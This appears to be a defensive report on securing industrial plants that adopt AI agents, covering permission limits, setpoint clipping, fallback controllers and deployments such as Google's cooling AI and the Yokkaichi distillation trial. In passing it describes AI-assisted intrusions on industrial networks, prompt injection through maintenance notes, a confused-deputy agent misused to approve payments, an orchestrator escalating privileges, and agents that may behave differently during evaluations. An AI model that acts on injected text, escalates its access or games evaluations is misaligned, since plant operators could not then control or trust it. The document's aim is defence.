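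Most of the testers have something to sell. Booz Allen advertises more than 500 OT security assessments, and in September it launched a product to counter autonomous AI attacks alongside its report on the threat (Booz Allen, 2026). Frenos and Forescout also sell security, and Anthropic sells access to Claude. These interests give the companies a reason to publicise their most striking runs, such as the one that took 16 minutes, though they are no reason to think the results are false. Frenos and Forescout published weak results along with strong ones. The UK institute has no security product to promote, so its finding that an agent could complete an industrial attack, though unreliably, is perhaps the safest to rely on.

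Some evidence comes from outside the laboratory. Pogorelec reports that in May 2026 the security company Dragos described an intrusion at several Mexican government organisations in which the attacker used commercial AI, mostly Claude. The AI mapped the networks and identified a water-sector management interface as a possible way into OT. Dragos found no evidence that the attacker reached the control systems, and the AI had not devised any new exploit. As in Booz Allen's test, the AI mainly reduced the time and expertise the attacker needed.

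### Limits that hold against a capable agent

Booz Allen's models began with almost no information about the factory and soon gathered enough to operate it. Plant owners should therefore assume that anyone who gets onto the network can find out what each device does and how to command it. They should assume the same of an agent they install themselves, and not expect it to leave the PLC alone just because its instructions don't mention it.

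Owners cannot rely on AI companies to prevent attacks. Booz Allen found that every leading US provider it tested now restricts models from carrying out attacks, through refusals, screening or special authorisation. But GLM-5.3-Flash, a Chinese model, runs on a user's own computer, where no provider can screen or monitor it. It scored 70 on the index's measure of how far a model gets through an attack, compared with 86 for the best US model.

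Changing default passwords would close one of the routes Booz Allen's models used most, and doing so protected some computers in Poland. The devices' own protocols are harder to secure. If a PLC does not check who sends a command, something else has to restrict commands, such as a firewall rule that lets only the supervisory system write to the PLC.

That rule gives no protection once an agent is on the supervisory system. Suppose the water works installs an operator's assistant on the supervisory server and gives it a read-only account. If the assistant can also run programs there, it may be able to change the dose through the server's open connection to the PLC, despite its read-only account. It would be safer to run the assistant on a separate computer with a copy of the archive. A larger plant could also give each process area its own gateway, so that taking over one does not open a path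 to fourteen devices at once.

Sabin notes that unexpected traffic can interfere with industrial systems, so even a failed attack may disrupt a plant. An agent that queries every device to learn the network could cause the same disruption, even if its task is legitimate. Read permission should therefore normally cover only the archive, and direct queries to a PLC should require a separate permission.

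The plant's own agent will often need a person's approval before it acts. Booz Allen's models waited for approval because the test's rules required it, and Pogorelec does not explain whether anything would have stopped a model that acted without it. A plant should not rely on the agent to wait. The agent's account could lack permission to change the setpoint, so that the operator has to enter any change herself. She also needs a measurement the agent cannot alter, since a model that controls the screens can make a bad request look reasonable. At the water works, she could test a sample of the water by hand.

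An agent's speed is one reason to set these limits in advance. In Ukraine, staff needed about an hour to cut the intruders off. An agent that crosses from the perimeter to the controls in 16 minutes could finish before staff agree on what to disconnect.

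## What should be secured first: access, visibility or manual operation

A plant usually can't finish all its security work before installing an AI system. It could start by limiting what the AI system can reach, finding out what is on its network, or making sure staff can run the process by hand. Starting with the control layer means deciding what the AI system can access, and who can change that access later, before the system goes live. This doesn't have to take most of the budget. Refusing a new account permission to move a valve often costs little, while teaching every shift to run a plant by hand can take months.

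### Who can grant what

The argument for this order starts from a property of permissions: a component that can change them effectively holds every permission it can grant. Suppose the water works runs its AI agents under an orchestrator, a program that hands out tasks and credentials. Agents kept getting locked out of their accounts, so someone let the orchestrator add accounts to the help desk group. The permissions now look like this:

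| Account or group | Power over the plant | What it can join or take over |
|---|---|---|
| Dosing agent | Write the chlorine setpoint | Nothing |
| Orchestrator | None | The help desk group |
| Help desk | None | Any staff account, by resetting its password |
| Operators | Change any setpoint | Nothing |
| Engineers | Change control logic | Nothing |
| Administrators | None | Any group |

On paper, the orchestrator has no power over the plant. But it can add itself to the help desk, reset an engineer's password and log in as that engineer:

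orchestrator → help desk → engineers → control logic

An account's real powers are its own plus those of every account that can be reached from it by following the arrows. Here the orchestrator can do everything in the table. If the help desk could reset only operators' passwords, the orchestrator would lose access to the control logic but could still change every setpoint. Removing the first arrow is better, because the orchestrator only needs to give the dosing agent one credential and has no use for the help desk.

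Being able to obtain a permission is slightly different from holding it. Each step needed to obtain it takes time and may leave a record, and a barrier outside the directory can stop the process. If the PLC's key switch is set to "Run", the orchestrator could log in as an engineer and still be unable to load new logic.

An account directory does not show every arrow the graph needs. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, which the Australian Signals Directorate wrote with agencies in four other countries, describes a hypothetical purchasing agent with broad access to a company's finances. An attacker takes over a minor tool that the agent uses, then gets the agent to change contracts and approve payments. The logs show only activity by a trusted agent. Security specialists call this a "confused deputy". At the water works, anyone who can write text that the dosing agent reads might be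 able to misuse the agent in the same way, so the graph needs an arrow from each of those people to the agent.

The Australian Signals Directorate advises barring agents from changing their own privileges. It also recommends that when one agent delegates to another, the grant have an expiry time and a recorded chain. With those records, a plant could check its graph against the grants actually made.

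### 400 points or 3

The second step concerns damage. A point is a single value in a control system, such as a setpoint or a valve position. Suppose one version of the dosing agent can write to all 400 points at the water works, and another can write to only 3: the chlorine setpoint and the speeds of two mixers.

The agent might make a mistake, such as confusing two similar labels and closing the valve to the town. An outsider might manipulate it through prompt injection, by hiding instructions in text that the model reads, perhaps in a maintenance note. Or someone might steal the agent's credential and send commands from a different program, in which case the model's training and instructions give no protection because the model isn't involved. In all three cases, the valve closes if the account can write to 400 points that include it, but the system refuses the command if the account can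 write only to 3 points that don't.

Having 3 points instead of 400 also makes testing practical. If each point had only two settings, 3 points would give 8 combinations and 400 would give about 2.6 × 10¹²⁰. With a more realistic 20 permitted values per point, 3 points give 8,000 combinations, which a simulator could test in a little over two hours at one per second.

But the number of points is a poor measure of danger, because most of the other 397 might be harmless and the chlorine setpoint might be the most dangerous of all. A mistake could affect any point the agent can write to, while an intruder will pick the most damaging one. The owners should therefore choose the 3 points based on the worst damage someone could do with them.

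### Checking a limit without understanding the model

A plant can test an access limit without knowing how the model works. On a test copy of the control system, a tester logs in with the agent's account and tries to write to all 400 points. The system should accept 3 attempts and refuse 397. The result still holds if the supplier replaces the model, as long as nobody has changed the rules or connections.

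Tests of the model's behaviour give weaker assurance. If the agent completes 1,000 trial tasks without attempting a forbidden command, the true rate of attempts could still be as high as about 3 in 1,000, by a standard statistical rule of thumb. At that rate, an agent doing 100 tasks a day might attempt one every three or four days. The estimate also assumes that the agent behaves the same way in service as in the trial, and the Australian Signals Directorate warns that agents may change their behaviour during evaluations.

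Engineers could instead try to inspect the model's reasoning with tools that explain its decisions. In their guidance on AI in OT, CISA and its partners encourage plants to explore such tools, but consider it an open question whether the tools are good enough for OT.

The permission test also has a gap because it covers only the routes the tester tries. The tester should try the forbidden commands from the agent's computer as well as from the agent's account, in case that computer has its own connection to the PLC.

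### The agencies do not rank access first

The joint guidance on AI in OT has four principles: understand AI, consider its use in the OT domain, establish governance and assurance, and build in oversight and failsafe practices. It includes access control among many other measures, such as staff training, encryption and testing, and does not put the control layer first.

The priority is an inference, partly from the more specific advice in the joint guidance. CISA and its partners prefer designs in which the plant pushes data out to the AI system, so the system doesn't need lasting access into the OT network. They also advise limiting active control by AI without a person involved. Both measures restrict what the AI system can do before anyone evaluates its performance.

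The guidance on agents gives privilege more weight. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners write that an agent's privileges "directly determine" the risk it can introduce, and that lapses in managing them can turn a faulty agent's impact "from minor to catastrophic." This is close to an argument for securing access first, but the document concerns agents in IT environments and recommends overlapping layers of protection. Applying it to a plant and putting access ahead of the other layers both go beyond what the document recommends.

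### Lee's case for visibility

Lee (2026), in *Critical infrastructure is racing to adopt AI. Why visibility must come first*, argues that plants need to see what is happening in their OT before they adopt AI quickly. Robert Lee, who runs the security company Dragos, reports that attackers are already studying control loops inside plants that don't monitor for intruders, and that many plants cannot establish what went wrong after an incident. An AI system that makes its own decisions adds another possible cause to investigate. If the chlorine dose jumps overnight, staff need records that show whether the cause was a bad sensor, a bad decision by the AI or an intruder.

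Access limits don't provide those records. Restricting the agent to 3 points can rule it out as the cause of a change elsewhere, but if one of those 3 points changed, staff still have to find out why.

Lee's main figure is that organisations with comprehensive OT visibility detected and contained ransomware in an average of 5 days, compared with 42 across the industry. Visibility may not explain the whole gap, because organisations that can afford thorough monitoring probably also have more staff, better backups and better-divided networks. Dragos' *SANS State of OT Security 2025* reports that organisations with comprehensive asset visibility are also better at dividing their networks. That could mean that visibility helps them set access rules, which supports Lee, or that well-run organisations do both.

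Five days is also a long time when an AI system has authority over equipment, because it could do damage within minutes. *CISOs say OT will survive a cyberattack* (Zorz, 2026) reports that survey respondents caught only 41% of industrial incidents within 24 hours, down from more than half in each of the previous two years. Better monitoring could shorten the delay, and an automatic system could respond faster than a person, but a command that access controls refuse needs no response.

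Incident data gives some support for securing access first. Muncaster (2026), in *OT Incidents Hit a Third of Industrial Organizations, SANS Finds*, reports that stolen or misused credentials shared between IT and OT tied with ransomware as the most commonly cited type of incident, at 31% each. Commenting on Dragos's 2026 report, SANS concluded that the same intrusions were slower and easier to manage where the network had a defensible structure, and that tools and staffing did not explain the difference. This also gives some support for access, but SANS listed gaps in visibility among the structural weaknesses too, so the comparison does not separate the effects of access and visibility.

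Dragos has a commercial interest in Lee's conclusion. An earlier version of his argument, Dragos' *Preparing Critical Infrastructure for the AI Revolution* (2026), recommends OT monitoring and names the company's own platform as an example. Lee is also less opposed to securing access first than the title suggests. By "first" he means before rapid AI adoption, not before access control. His list of actions begins with AI governance, including the testing that plants already apply to control systems, followed by monitoring and then planning for failure.

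### The coalition's case for manual operation

The OT Cyber Coalition's *The Missing Pillar of AI Security*, published in November 2026, argues that resilience should be a central objective of US policy on AI security. Resilience here means keeping essential services running during a disruption and restoring them afterwards. The coalition held four roundtables with nearly 70 participants and produced 18 recommendations, which also cover basic security and the use of AI for defence.

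The coalition cites a SANS survey in which only 15% of respondents said they could fully sustain manual operation beyond 48 hours. According to Zorz, SANS asked 696 practitioners whether their critical processes could keep producing safely by hand, without central control software. Another 34% said they were partly capable, and 40% did not know. The 40% is perhaps more worrying than the 15%, because a plant that has never tried manual operation is likely to discover its problems during an emergency.

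Security chiefs in a smaller sample were much more confident. Everyone who answered expected their plant to keep running through a complete compromise of its IT, and 62% expected to rely temporarily on manual controls. The two results don't directly contradict each other because the questions differed. A plant can lose its office computers and keep its control software. Still, leaders reported that plant managers and frontline staff, who would have to run the plant by hand, were required to take part in only 58% of their OT security exercises, compared with 83% for the IT security team.

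Manual operation covers failures that access limits cannot, as the recovery in Ukraine showed. Lee raises the possibility that an AI supplier goes out of business and its product stops working overnight. A plant with perfect access rules would still need a way to run without it. And if the agent has chosen the chlorine dose for three years, the operators may have lost the skill to choose it themselves.

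Manual operation usually takes effect after something has gone wrong, which is a weakness of securing it first. It could shorten a blackout, but it can't recall overdosed water that has already left the water works or undo an explosion. The control layer also has to guarantee that a pump's manual switch overrides the agent. If the agent can override the switch, or lock operators out of their accounts, staff may be unable to take over even if they have trained for it.

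The right order depends partly on what the AI does. An agent should have access limits and a manual override it can't disable before it gets permission to write to equipment. If a model only receives data through a one-way connection, the main access question is already settled, and monitoring or manual drills should probably come next. A plant that already cannot run without its AI system has an urgent resilience problem, even if the system's permissions are tight.

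The coalition's members would probably also benefit from more public money for OT security. In a submission to the US standards institute, the OT Cyber Coalition described itself as a group of "leading cybersecurity vendors" founded by Claroty, Forescout, Honeywell, Nozomi Networks and Tenable. SANS sells training, and its presentation of the survey had sponsors, as SANS (2026) acknowledges. These interests don't make the 15% figure wrong, and the basic remedy, practising with the operators, doesn't require buying a product.

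### Objections to starting with access

**A policy cannot cover equipment that nobody knows about.** Only 13% of respondents to the SANS survey claimed full visibility across the stages of an attack. In an earlier SANS survey, monitoring dropped sharply at the levels closest to the equipment. A US government watchdog found that only 7 of 22 agencies had fully met requirements to list their networked OT and other connected devices, about two years after the deadline (Greig, 2026, *Cyber experts call on CISA to create mandatory federal OT rules*).

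The best reply is to list what the agent may do and refuse everything else. If the dosing agent's rule names 3 points, a forgotten 401st point is off limits even if nobody knows it exists. The Australian Signals Directorate similarly recommends refusing any agent that isn't in a trusted registry and regularly comparing the registry with the agents actually running.

These limits handle unknown equipment better than unknown connections. A firewall cannot block a command that reaches the PLC through a forgotten modem, as the attack on the smaller Polish heat plant showed. Before relying on the limits, operators have to find the connections around the AI system and the equipment it could affect. Lee is therefore partly right, but this is a much smaller job than monitoring the whole plant.

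**Many old controllers cannot check who is sending a command.** CISA notes that many also use protocols that make active scanning risky, and that plants that run almost constantly have few chances to patch or upgrade their controllers. In The IT Nerd's *New report urges stronger OT security as AI-powered attacks threaten critical infrastructure* (2026), John Strand, who owns a security company, says that some old systems can't even be isolated from the rest of the network without serious operational problems, and that people who write recommendations often don't understand this.

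Strand is right about retrofitting an entire plant, but the AI system is a new addition, so the plant's owners can decide where to connect it without replacing the PLC. They can send it a copy of the data and put a separate device in front of the PLC to check any commands it sends back. This addresses only the risk that the AI adds, and won't stop an intruder who reaches the PLC by another route. If the plant can't place any check between the AI system and the PLC, it has a good reason not to give the AI system write access to that PLC.

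**A permitted command can still do harm.** The Australian Signals Directorate gives the example of an agent that installs software updates and has broad write access to files. A malicious insider asks it to install an update and "clean up the firewall logs", and the agent does both because its permissions allow it. Narrower permissions would have prevented the harm, since installing updates doesn't require deleting logs.

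The dosing agent is harder to secure because it needs permission to change the chlorine dose, and access rules can't ensure that a permitted dose is a good one. A dose that is right in August may be wrong in January. The agent could also wear out a mixer by switching between two permitted speeds every few seconds. Testing all 8,000 combinations of values would not reveal that, because the damage comes from the sequence.

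Access restrictions can make the remaining problem small enough for engineers to work on. If the AI can change only 3 points, engineers can set a range and a maximum rate of change for each, and decide which changes need an operator's approval. They would struggle to do this well for 400 points. An independent shutdown is still necessary because a harmful sequence of changes may get past all of these limits.

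**A central permission system is itself a target.** The Australian Signals Directorate recommends checking each of an agent's requests at a central policy decision point, which determines whether the rules permit the request. A separate enforcement point then enforces the decision. An intruder who controls the decision point could approve any request. Account directories shared between an office and a plant already carry this risk.

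Scattering the permissions across many devices wouldn't necessarily be safer, as the default passwords at the Polish wind and solar sites showed. With a central system, a plant has fewer places to protect and can withdraw an agent's access everywhere at once. Such a system would be very useful to an intruder because most of the arrows in the graph start from it, which is also the reason to protect it early.

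The plant should also keep some limits that the central system can't change. If the PLC's logic caps the dose at 2.0 milligrams per litre and its key is at "Run", an intruder who takes over the decision point can approve a dose of 12 but can't make the PLC accept it. The central system can't override a data diode or an independent shutdown either.

The decision point may fail without an attack. The enforcement point can then block the agent's commands, so the PLC holds the last approved setpoint. The operator's local controls should keep working, because she may need them before anyone can repair the decision point.

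## AI systems allowed to operate live equipment: data-centre cooling, a chemical plant and intrusion response

Some AI systems already have permission to send commands to working equipment. Google let one adjust the cooling of its data centres, and a chemical plant in Japan let another move two valves. Researchers in Stockholm have built an agent that restarts industrial equipment when it detects a possible intrusion, but they have tried it only on a replica network. These systems differ in what they can change, what checks their commands and how staff can take over.

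### Cooling Google's data centres

DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, began with a system that only gave advice. In 2016 its engineers trained neural networks, programs that learn patterns from examples, on records from thousands of sensors in Google's data centres. One group of networks predicted energy efficiency. Two more groups predicted temperature and pressure over the next hour, to check that recommendations would keep both within limits. In a test at a working data centre, DeepMind reported a 40% cut in the energy used for cooling and a 15% cut in the site's total energy overhead. With a cut of that size, a site that used 20 units of overhead for every 100 units of computing would use 17.

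That system needed only permission to read data, because operators vetted each recommendation and made the changes themselves. Gamble and Gao (2018), in *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control*, report that operators complained of the effort and supervision this required and asked whether they could get similar savings without it. By August 2018, an AI system was controlling the cooling directly in several data centres.

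The new system worked in five-minute cycles. A program in Google's cloud collected readings from the sensors, and its neural networks predicted how different combinations of actions would affect energy use and temperature. Of the billions of possible actions, the program dropped those whose predicted effects were too uncertain and those that broke limits the operators had written, then chose the one with the lowest predicted energy use. It sent this choice to the data centre, where the local control system checked it against a separate set of limits before carrying it out.

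The second, local check still works if someone hijacks the cloud program or a fault makes that program skip its own list of limits. This protection depends on the cloud program having no permission to edit the local limits. It also fails if both lists contain the same wrong number.

Operators could leave AI control at any time, and the cooling would return to the rules that had run it before. Gamble and Gao list eight safety mechanisms, five of which deal with detecting trouble or taking control away from the AI: continuous monitoring, automatic failover, a smooth transfer during failover, the older rules as a backup and a human override.

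When autonomous control began, the data centres used 12% less energy per unit of cooling than before, and nine months later they used about 30% less. The 40% reduction from 2016 isn't directly comparable, because it came from switching the recommendations on and off at a live site, but Gamble and Gao do say they gave up some savings by keeping the AI within a narrow operating range. They attribute the improvement over time to more data, though a comparison with past performance can't rule out the weather or software changes as causes.

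*Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) reports a later experiment with a better comparison. The researchers put a similar AI system in charge of cooling at a university and at a complex with shops, flats and a clinic. For three months at each site, the AI alternated daily with a conventional controller from Trane Technologies, and the researchers compared hours with similar weather and demand. Cooling used about 9% less energy under the AI at one site and 13% less at the other. Engineers had tuned the conventional controller beforehand, so it was a fairly strong baseline. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) classes this work as two field experiments, not a broad, lasting rollout.

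The survey also does not count Google's data-centre system as confirmed reinforcement learning, a method in which a program learns from the results of its actions. Luo and colleagues, however, describe their own reinforcement-learning algorithm as similar to Google's. Google's system had the same permissions whichever description is right.

### Limiting the size and speed of a change

In Luo and colleagues' experiment, the building's own control system could modify an AI command before passing it to the equipment. One simple way to do this is to clip the command, which means replacing a value outside the permitted limits with the nearest value inside them. Suppose an agent at the water works proposes a chlorine setpoint every five minutes. The PLC could process each request in two steps:

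request within range = min(max(request, lowest), highest)

new setpoint = min(max(request within range, old setpoint − step), old setpoint + step)

The first line keeps the dose within a fixed range, and the second limits how much it can change at once. Suppose the range is 0.8 to 1.5 milligrams per litre, the maximum step is 0.05 and the current setpoint is 1.0.

| Agent's request | After the range limit | New setpoint |
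|---|---|---|
| 1.03 | 1.03 | 1.03 |
| 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.05 |
| 12 | 1.5 | 1.05 |
| 0 | 0.8 | 0.95 |

If the agent keeps requesting 12, the setpoint takes ten steps, or 50 minutes, to reach 1.5, where the range limit stops it. That gives an operator time to notice, and the limit applies even if no one notices.

The step has to depend on elapsed time. If the PLC allowed a change of 0.05 for every message it received, a faulty agent sending one message a second could move the dose from 1.0 to 1.5 in ten seconds.

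Clipping can also hide a fault. A request for 1.4 might be a sensible response to warm weather, but a request for 12 means something has gone badly wrong. The PLC could clip the first and reject the second, holding the old setpoint and raising an alarm. It should also report the setpoint it used to the agent. Otherwise, an AI system that learns from its own commands might learn to treat a dose of 12 as harmless, when the water received only 1.05.

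Rate limits slow down useful changes too. If a storm washes dirt into the reservoir and the water suddenly needs more chlorine, the agent will take 40 minutes to raise the setpoint to 1.4. The owners could let the operator move the setpoint faster than the agent can, since she can test the water by hand first.

Writing a full set of limits is harder than this example suggests. Luo and colleagues' system had 59 limits on its actions, some based on values the building's managers had picked. In some situations the limits conflicted and left no permitted action. Someone has to decide in advance what the equipment does when that happens, such as holding its last setting.

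### Permitted commands that add up to harm

Luo and colleagues distinguish limits on actions from limits on outcomes. A program can guarantee that it will never request a setpoint above 1.5, because it chooses the request. But it can't guarantee that the water temperature will stay below some value for the next hour, because that also depends on the weather, the equipment and the program's earlier actions.

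Suppose the water works lets an agent control the flow into and out of a storage tank, and either flow can be anywhere from 80 to 120 cubic metres an hour. An inflow of 120 is permitted, and so is an outflow of 80. Together they have this effect:

change in volume = (inflow − outflow) × time = (120 − 80) × 2.5 hours = 100 cubic metres

A tank with 100 cubic metres of spare room would now be full and about to overflow. The agent never sent a forbidden command, and the rate limit would only have delayed the overflow. The opposite pair of settings would empty the tank. A single setting can also do harm if it is held too long. A chlorine dose of 0.8 might be fine for an hour but leave the far end of the town's pipes with too little disinfectant after three days.

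An AI system can try to predict such outcomes before it acts. Luo and colleagues' system considered 100,000 possible actions in each cycle. It used several neural networks to predict the result of each, and treated disagreement among them as a sign of uncertainty. It discarded an action if:

predicted outcome + caution factor × disagreement > limit

For example, suppose chilled water must stay at or below 8.0°C. The networks predict a peak of 7.6°C on average, and their disagreement is 0.3°C. A caution factor of 1 gives a total of 7.9°C, so the action remains available. A factor of 2 gives 8.2°C, so the program discards the action.

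This method is only as reliable as the AI's predictions. In the live tests, the AI kept within its 24 outcome limits most of the time, about as often as the conventional controller did. Both controllers broke some limits because people had set them too tightly. Such breaches are tolerable when they affect comfort in a shopping centre, but not when they involve a tank of toxic liquid. An ordinary controller should measure the tank's level itself and close the inlet when the tank is nearly full, whatever the AI predicts.

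### Two valves on a distillation column

A plant in Yokkaichi, Japan, makes butadiene, an ingredient of synthetic rubber. It purifies the butadiene in a distillation column, a tall vessel that separates substances by their boiling points. The column runs on waste heat topped up with steam, which costs money. Changes in the weather could upset the column's balance, and the plant's automatic controls couldn't keep the liquid at the right level, so operators set two valves by hand.

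Yokogawa, a Japanese maker of control systems, and JSR, which then owned the plant, let a reinforcement-learning system control those valves from 17 January to 21 February 2022. Yokogawa (2022) reports that the system ran for 35 days without a break.

The AI set each valve's opening directly instead of changing a setpoint. At the water works, this would be like setting the dosing pump to 50% instead of setting the chlorine target to 1.2. The PLC would then no longer slow the pump as the chlorine rose, so the pump would stay at 50% until the next command, even if the AI had crashed.

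Everything else stayed with conventional equipment. Yokogawa's ordinary control system, CENTUM VP, managed the operation. The plant also kept its existing interlocks, which block an action unless certain conditions hold, and its emergency shutdown devices. The companies had a plan for what staff would do if the AI malfunctioned.

They had spent 18 months on the project, giving the AI more authority in stages. It first learned on a simulator built from the plant's design information. Engineers then compared its choices with past records and live data, and asked experienced operators whether the choices were satisfactory. During this stage, operators typed the AI's valve settings into the control system themselves, according to Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine*. Google had also moved from recommendations to direct control. This order lets staff judge an AI's decisions on the real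 process before its account has permission to change anything.

Yokogawa reports that the product met its specifications throughout the trial and that the AI needed essentially no human intervention. But the AI moved the valves in ways the operators hadn't thought of, and several were uneasy enough to phone a member of the production team and ask whether they could stop it. They had the means to stop it but seem to have been unsure whether they were allowed to. A plant should settle this before an AI system goes live, because an operator who has to phone first may stop it too late.

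ENEOS Materials, which by then owned the plant, formally adopted the system after almost a year of operation. Yokogawa (2023) says the system handled outdoor temperature swings of about 40°C and cut steam use by 40% compared with earlier manual operation. Both companies had reasons to present the project well, but almost a year of saleable product is good evidence that the AI could do this one narrow task.

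How much the AI itself changed is less clear. Yokogawa wrote in 2023 that the same control model could stay in use after maintenance work had modified the plant, but it later described a new version that started in April 2022, after a maintenance shutdown. Unless these were different shutdowns, the two statements are hard to reconcile. A new version can move both valves differently, so loading one is a change to control logic and should require an engineer's permission, even if the AI's user account stays the same.

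### Handing control back

Staff at Yokkaichi told Yokogawa that if anything went wrong, they could stop the AI and go back to normal operation. Operators had normally set those two valves by hand. Google's cooling system could return to automatic rules, so it didn't rely on operators staying in practice.

At the water works, the fallback could be the PLC's old program with a fixed chlorine target of 1.0. The PLC would switch to it if the operator pressed a button, the agent missed two updates in a row, or the measured chlorine went outside set limits. The agent should not be able to block the switch. If the agent had left the setpoint at 1.4, the PLC could lower it in steps of 0.05 over 40 minutes to avoid a sudden change. It would need a faster method for emergencies.

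The trusted controller takes over whatever situation the AI has left behind. Luo and colleagues excluded the first two hours after each handover from their analysis because the previous controller's decisions could still affect the results. In the tank example, if only 10 cubic metres of room remain when the fallback starts, and inflow exceeds outflow by 40 cubic metres an hour, the tank will overflow in 15 minutes. A fallback that reduces the flow gradually might not prevent this. The PLC should therefore switch controllers while the tank still has enough room for the trusted one to recover.

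A simple fallback controller shares some of the AI's weaknesses. For example, a faulty chlorine sensor that reads low would give both a wrong reading. Like manual operation, a fallback controller needs regular trials. In their experiment, Luo and colleagues ran the conventional controller every other day to get a fair comparison, which also regularly confirmed that the controller still worked. A plant could get much the same benefit by running without its AI for a day each month.

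### What plants permit in 2025 and 2026

Since the Yokkaichi trial, Yokogawa has moved to larger processes. In October 2025 it announced that several coordinated AI agents were directly controlling acid gas removal at Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia (Yokogawa, 2025). The process uses a chemical called an amine to remove corrosive and poisonous gases from natural gas. The agents are reinforcement-learning programs like the one at Yokkaichi, not language models. Yokogawa trained them on a simulator, introduced them in three phases and connected them to the plant's control system so that its existing safety functions still applied.

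In early results, the plant used 10% to 15% less amine and steam and about 5% less electricity, and needed far fewer manual interventions. Yokogawa was still evaluating the system in detail at the time. It didn't publish which valves the agents could move or how far, so outsiders can't tell how much of the safety came from the agents' decisions rather than from limits on their commands.

In June 2025, Yokogawa published plans for the next generation of CENTUM, describing AI that "can take over from operators" for long periods of stable running (Yokogawa, 2025). On 19 November 2026, the company began selling a version with AI functions built in as standard (Yokogawa, 2026). Customers have installed more than 30,000 CENTUM systems since 1975, but only plants that adopt the new version will have the built-in functions, and some of those plants may leave them switched off.

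The new version also changes where the AI runs. Le Fil IA's *L'IA de conduite de Yokogawa devient une fonction standard de CENTUM* (2026), a French news summary written by AI, describes an "AI control block" inside the field controller, the device that runs the ordinary control loops. Operators follow it from their usual screens. If that is right, the AI no longer needs a network connection to send its commands, so a network fault can't interrupt them and an intruder can't alter them on the way. But staff also can't isolate the AI by unplugging a cable or blocking it at a firewall, so they need a switch in the controller that turns off the AI block and leaves the other loops running. Anyone who can load programs into that controller may also be able to replace the AI's model, so protecting the engineering workstation matters more.

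In June 2026 Honeywell, another maker of control systems, introduced Experion Cognition, a platform whose agents take on part of the operator's job by making recommendations and some automated decisions. Hydrocarbon Processing's *Honeywell introduces Experion Cognition to deliver autonomous control room operations* (2026) reports a live demonstration at a petrochemical complex in Ruwais, Abu Dhabi, where the agents handle abnormal situations on the operator's behalf. A Honeywell executive said the product brings autonomous control rooms "into production". The plant's owner, Borouge International, called the project a proof of concept and planned further work before deciding where else to use it.

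Handling abnormal situations is harder than holding a level steady. They are rare, so the agents have fewer real examples to learn from, and the right response may involve equipment across the whole plant. An agent that can respond to any of them would need write access to many more points than the two valves at Yokkaichi. The plant could limit that access by approving one type of response at a time, such as reducing the feed to a single unit when its pressure rises.

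Other new products leave the decision with staff. ControlRooms, a Texas company, launched four agents in September 2026. According to Chemical Online's *ControlRooms Unveils First Agentic Troubleshooting System For Chemical & Energy Operations*, they detect problems early and help plant teams resolve them. Nearly all of this evidence comes from companies announcing their own products, so it shows what some plants now permit but not how many do. Krans and Idzikowski report that most industrial agents still only monitor and recommend, which remains a better guide to normal practice than these announcements.

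### An agent that restarts equipment

Staff in Ukraine needed about an hour to cut off the intruders, and a program that acts every 30 seconds could respond much sooner. In *Learning Intrusion Response Strategies for OT Systems*, Le and Stadler (2026) trained such a program at KTH Royal Institute of Technology in Stockholm. They built a software replica of an industrial network with two operator screens, an engineering workstation, two PLCs and two water tanks. Scripted attackers scanned the network, guessed passwords and tampered with the tanks while the researchers recorded the traffic in 40,000 periods of 30 seconds, or about 14 days.

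In each period, the agent receives six counts of packets, the small units in which networks carry data. One covers traffic between the main parts of the network, three cover traffic between the office network and each of the three supervisory computers, and two cover traffic between the supervisory network and each PLC. None of the counts measures the tanks, so the agent has to infer from traffic alone whether an intruder is present and how far the attack has progressed.

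It then chooses one of seven actions. It can do nothing, reset one of the three supervisory computers, reset one of the two tank processes, or reset everything. A reset reboots the target, replaces its login details and gives it a new network address.

The best version of the agent keeps 500 guesses about the state of the network and updates them every period. Le and Stadler tested it on the replica against three kinds of attacker: one that took the quickest route to the tanks, one that explored first and one that changed its route after a reset. In each case, its total cost was close to that of an idealised agent that could see everything the attacker did. Le and Stadler's agent performed somewhat worse on the replica than in the simulation where it had trained.

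Pogorelec (2026), in *Turn it off and on again, but for critical infrastructure*, points out that the agent updates its guesses using a model of how the attacker behaves, which a real plant wouldn't have for a new intruder. The traffic data was also limited. Le and Stadler calculated that a full model of how traffic varies with the state of the network would need about 100 million observations, so they used a simpler one. *A Cyber Range Evaluation of Inductive Autonomous Network Incident Response Agents* (2026) reports that all the earlier evaluations it found had data-modelling problems that limit practical use.

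How readily the agent restarts a process depends on the penalties its designers chose. Le and Stadler deducted 10 points for each period in which an intruder had corrupted a tank process, 3 for restarting a tank process and 2 for restarting a supervisory computer. Restarting a healthy tank process three times therefore loses 9 points, less than one period of tampering.

Le and Stadler compared the agent with a simpler rule whose thresholds come from the reset costs. If the threshold for a tank is the 3 points that a reset costs, the rule restarts it when:

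chance of tampering × 10 > 3

The rule triggers a restart as soon as the estimated chance that the tank needs one passes 30%. If the estimate is accurate, about seven in ten restarts made just above that threshold would be unnecessary. This may be acceptable for an emulated water tank that restarts quickly. But restarting a distillation column could spoil hours of production, and doing so at the wrong moment could be dangerous. If the penalty for an unnecessary restart were 8 points, the same rule would trigger a restart only when the chance reached 80%.

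The results don't settle whether the agent restarts tanks too readily. Total cost combines needless restarts with damage by intruders, so an agent could score well while restarting healthy tanks fairly often. A plant's owners would need the two figures separately. Le and Stadler haven't yet included operational safety limits on the agent's actions, but they plan to add them when they test the approach on industrial equipment with a partner.

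This agent has more authority in one respect than the AI systems that ran the cooling and the distillation column. A reset replaces login details, so the agent can affect who has access to a machine, which is close to an administrator's power. An intruder who took over the agent could lock the operators out. Even without taking it over, an intruder might be able to make it restart the tanks by sending traffic that resembles an attack.

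Clipping doesn't help here, because a PLC can't carry out part of a restart. The owners could instead set different permissions for different actions, letting the agent reset an operator's screen on its own if another screen is working, but requiring a person's approval to restart a tank. They should also limit how many computers it can reset within an hour, because three individually permitted resets in quick succession could leave the operators with no working screen during an attack.

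## The 2025 joint guidance on AI in operational technology

On 3 December 2025, CISA and eight partner agencies published 25 pages of joint advice for companies that run essential services. The agencies come from the US, Australia, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the UK. The advice covers machine learning, language models and AI agents, and the agencies note that operators can also apply it to older kinds of automation.

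The first of the four principles is to understand AI, including how it fails and how staff can lose skills by relying on it. The second is to work out whether the plant has a good reason to use it. The third is governance, which covers who is responsible for the system and how the plant tests it. The fourth is to keep the system under human oversight and give it a safe way to fail.

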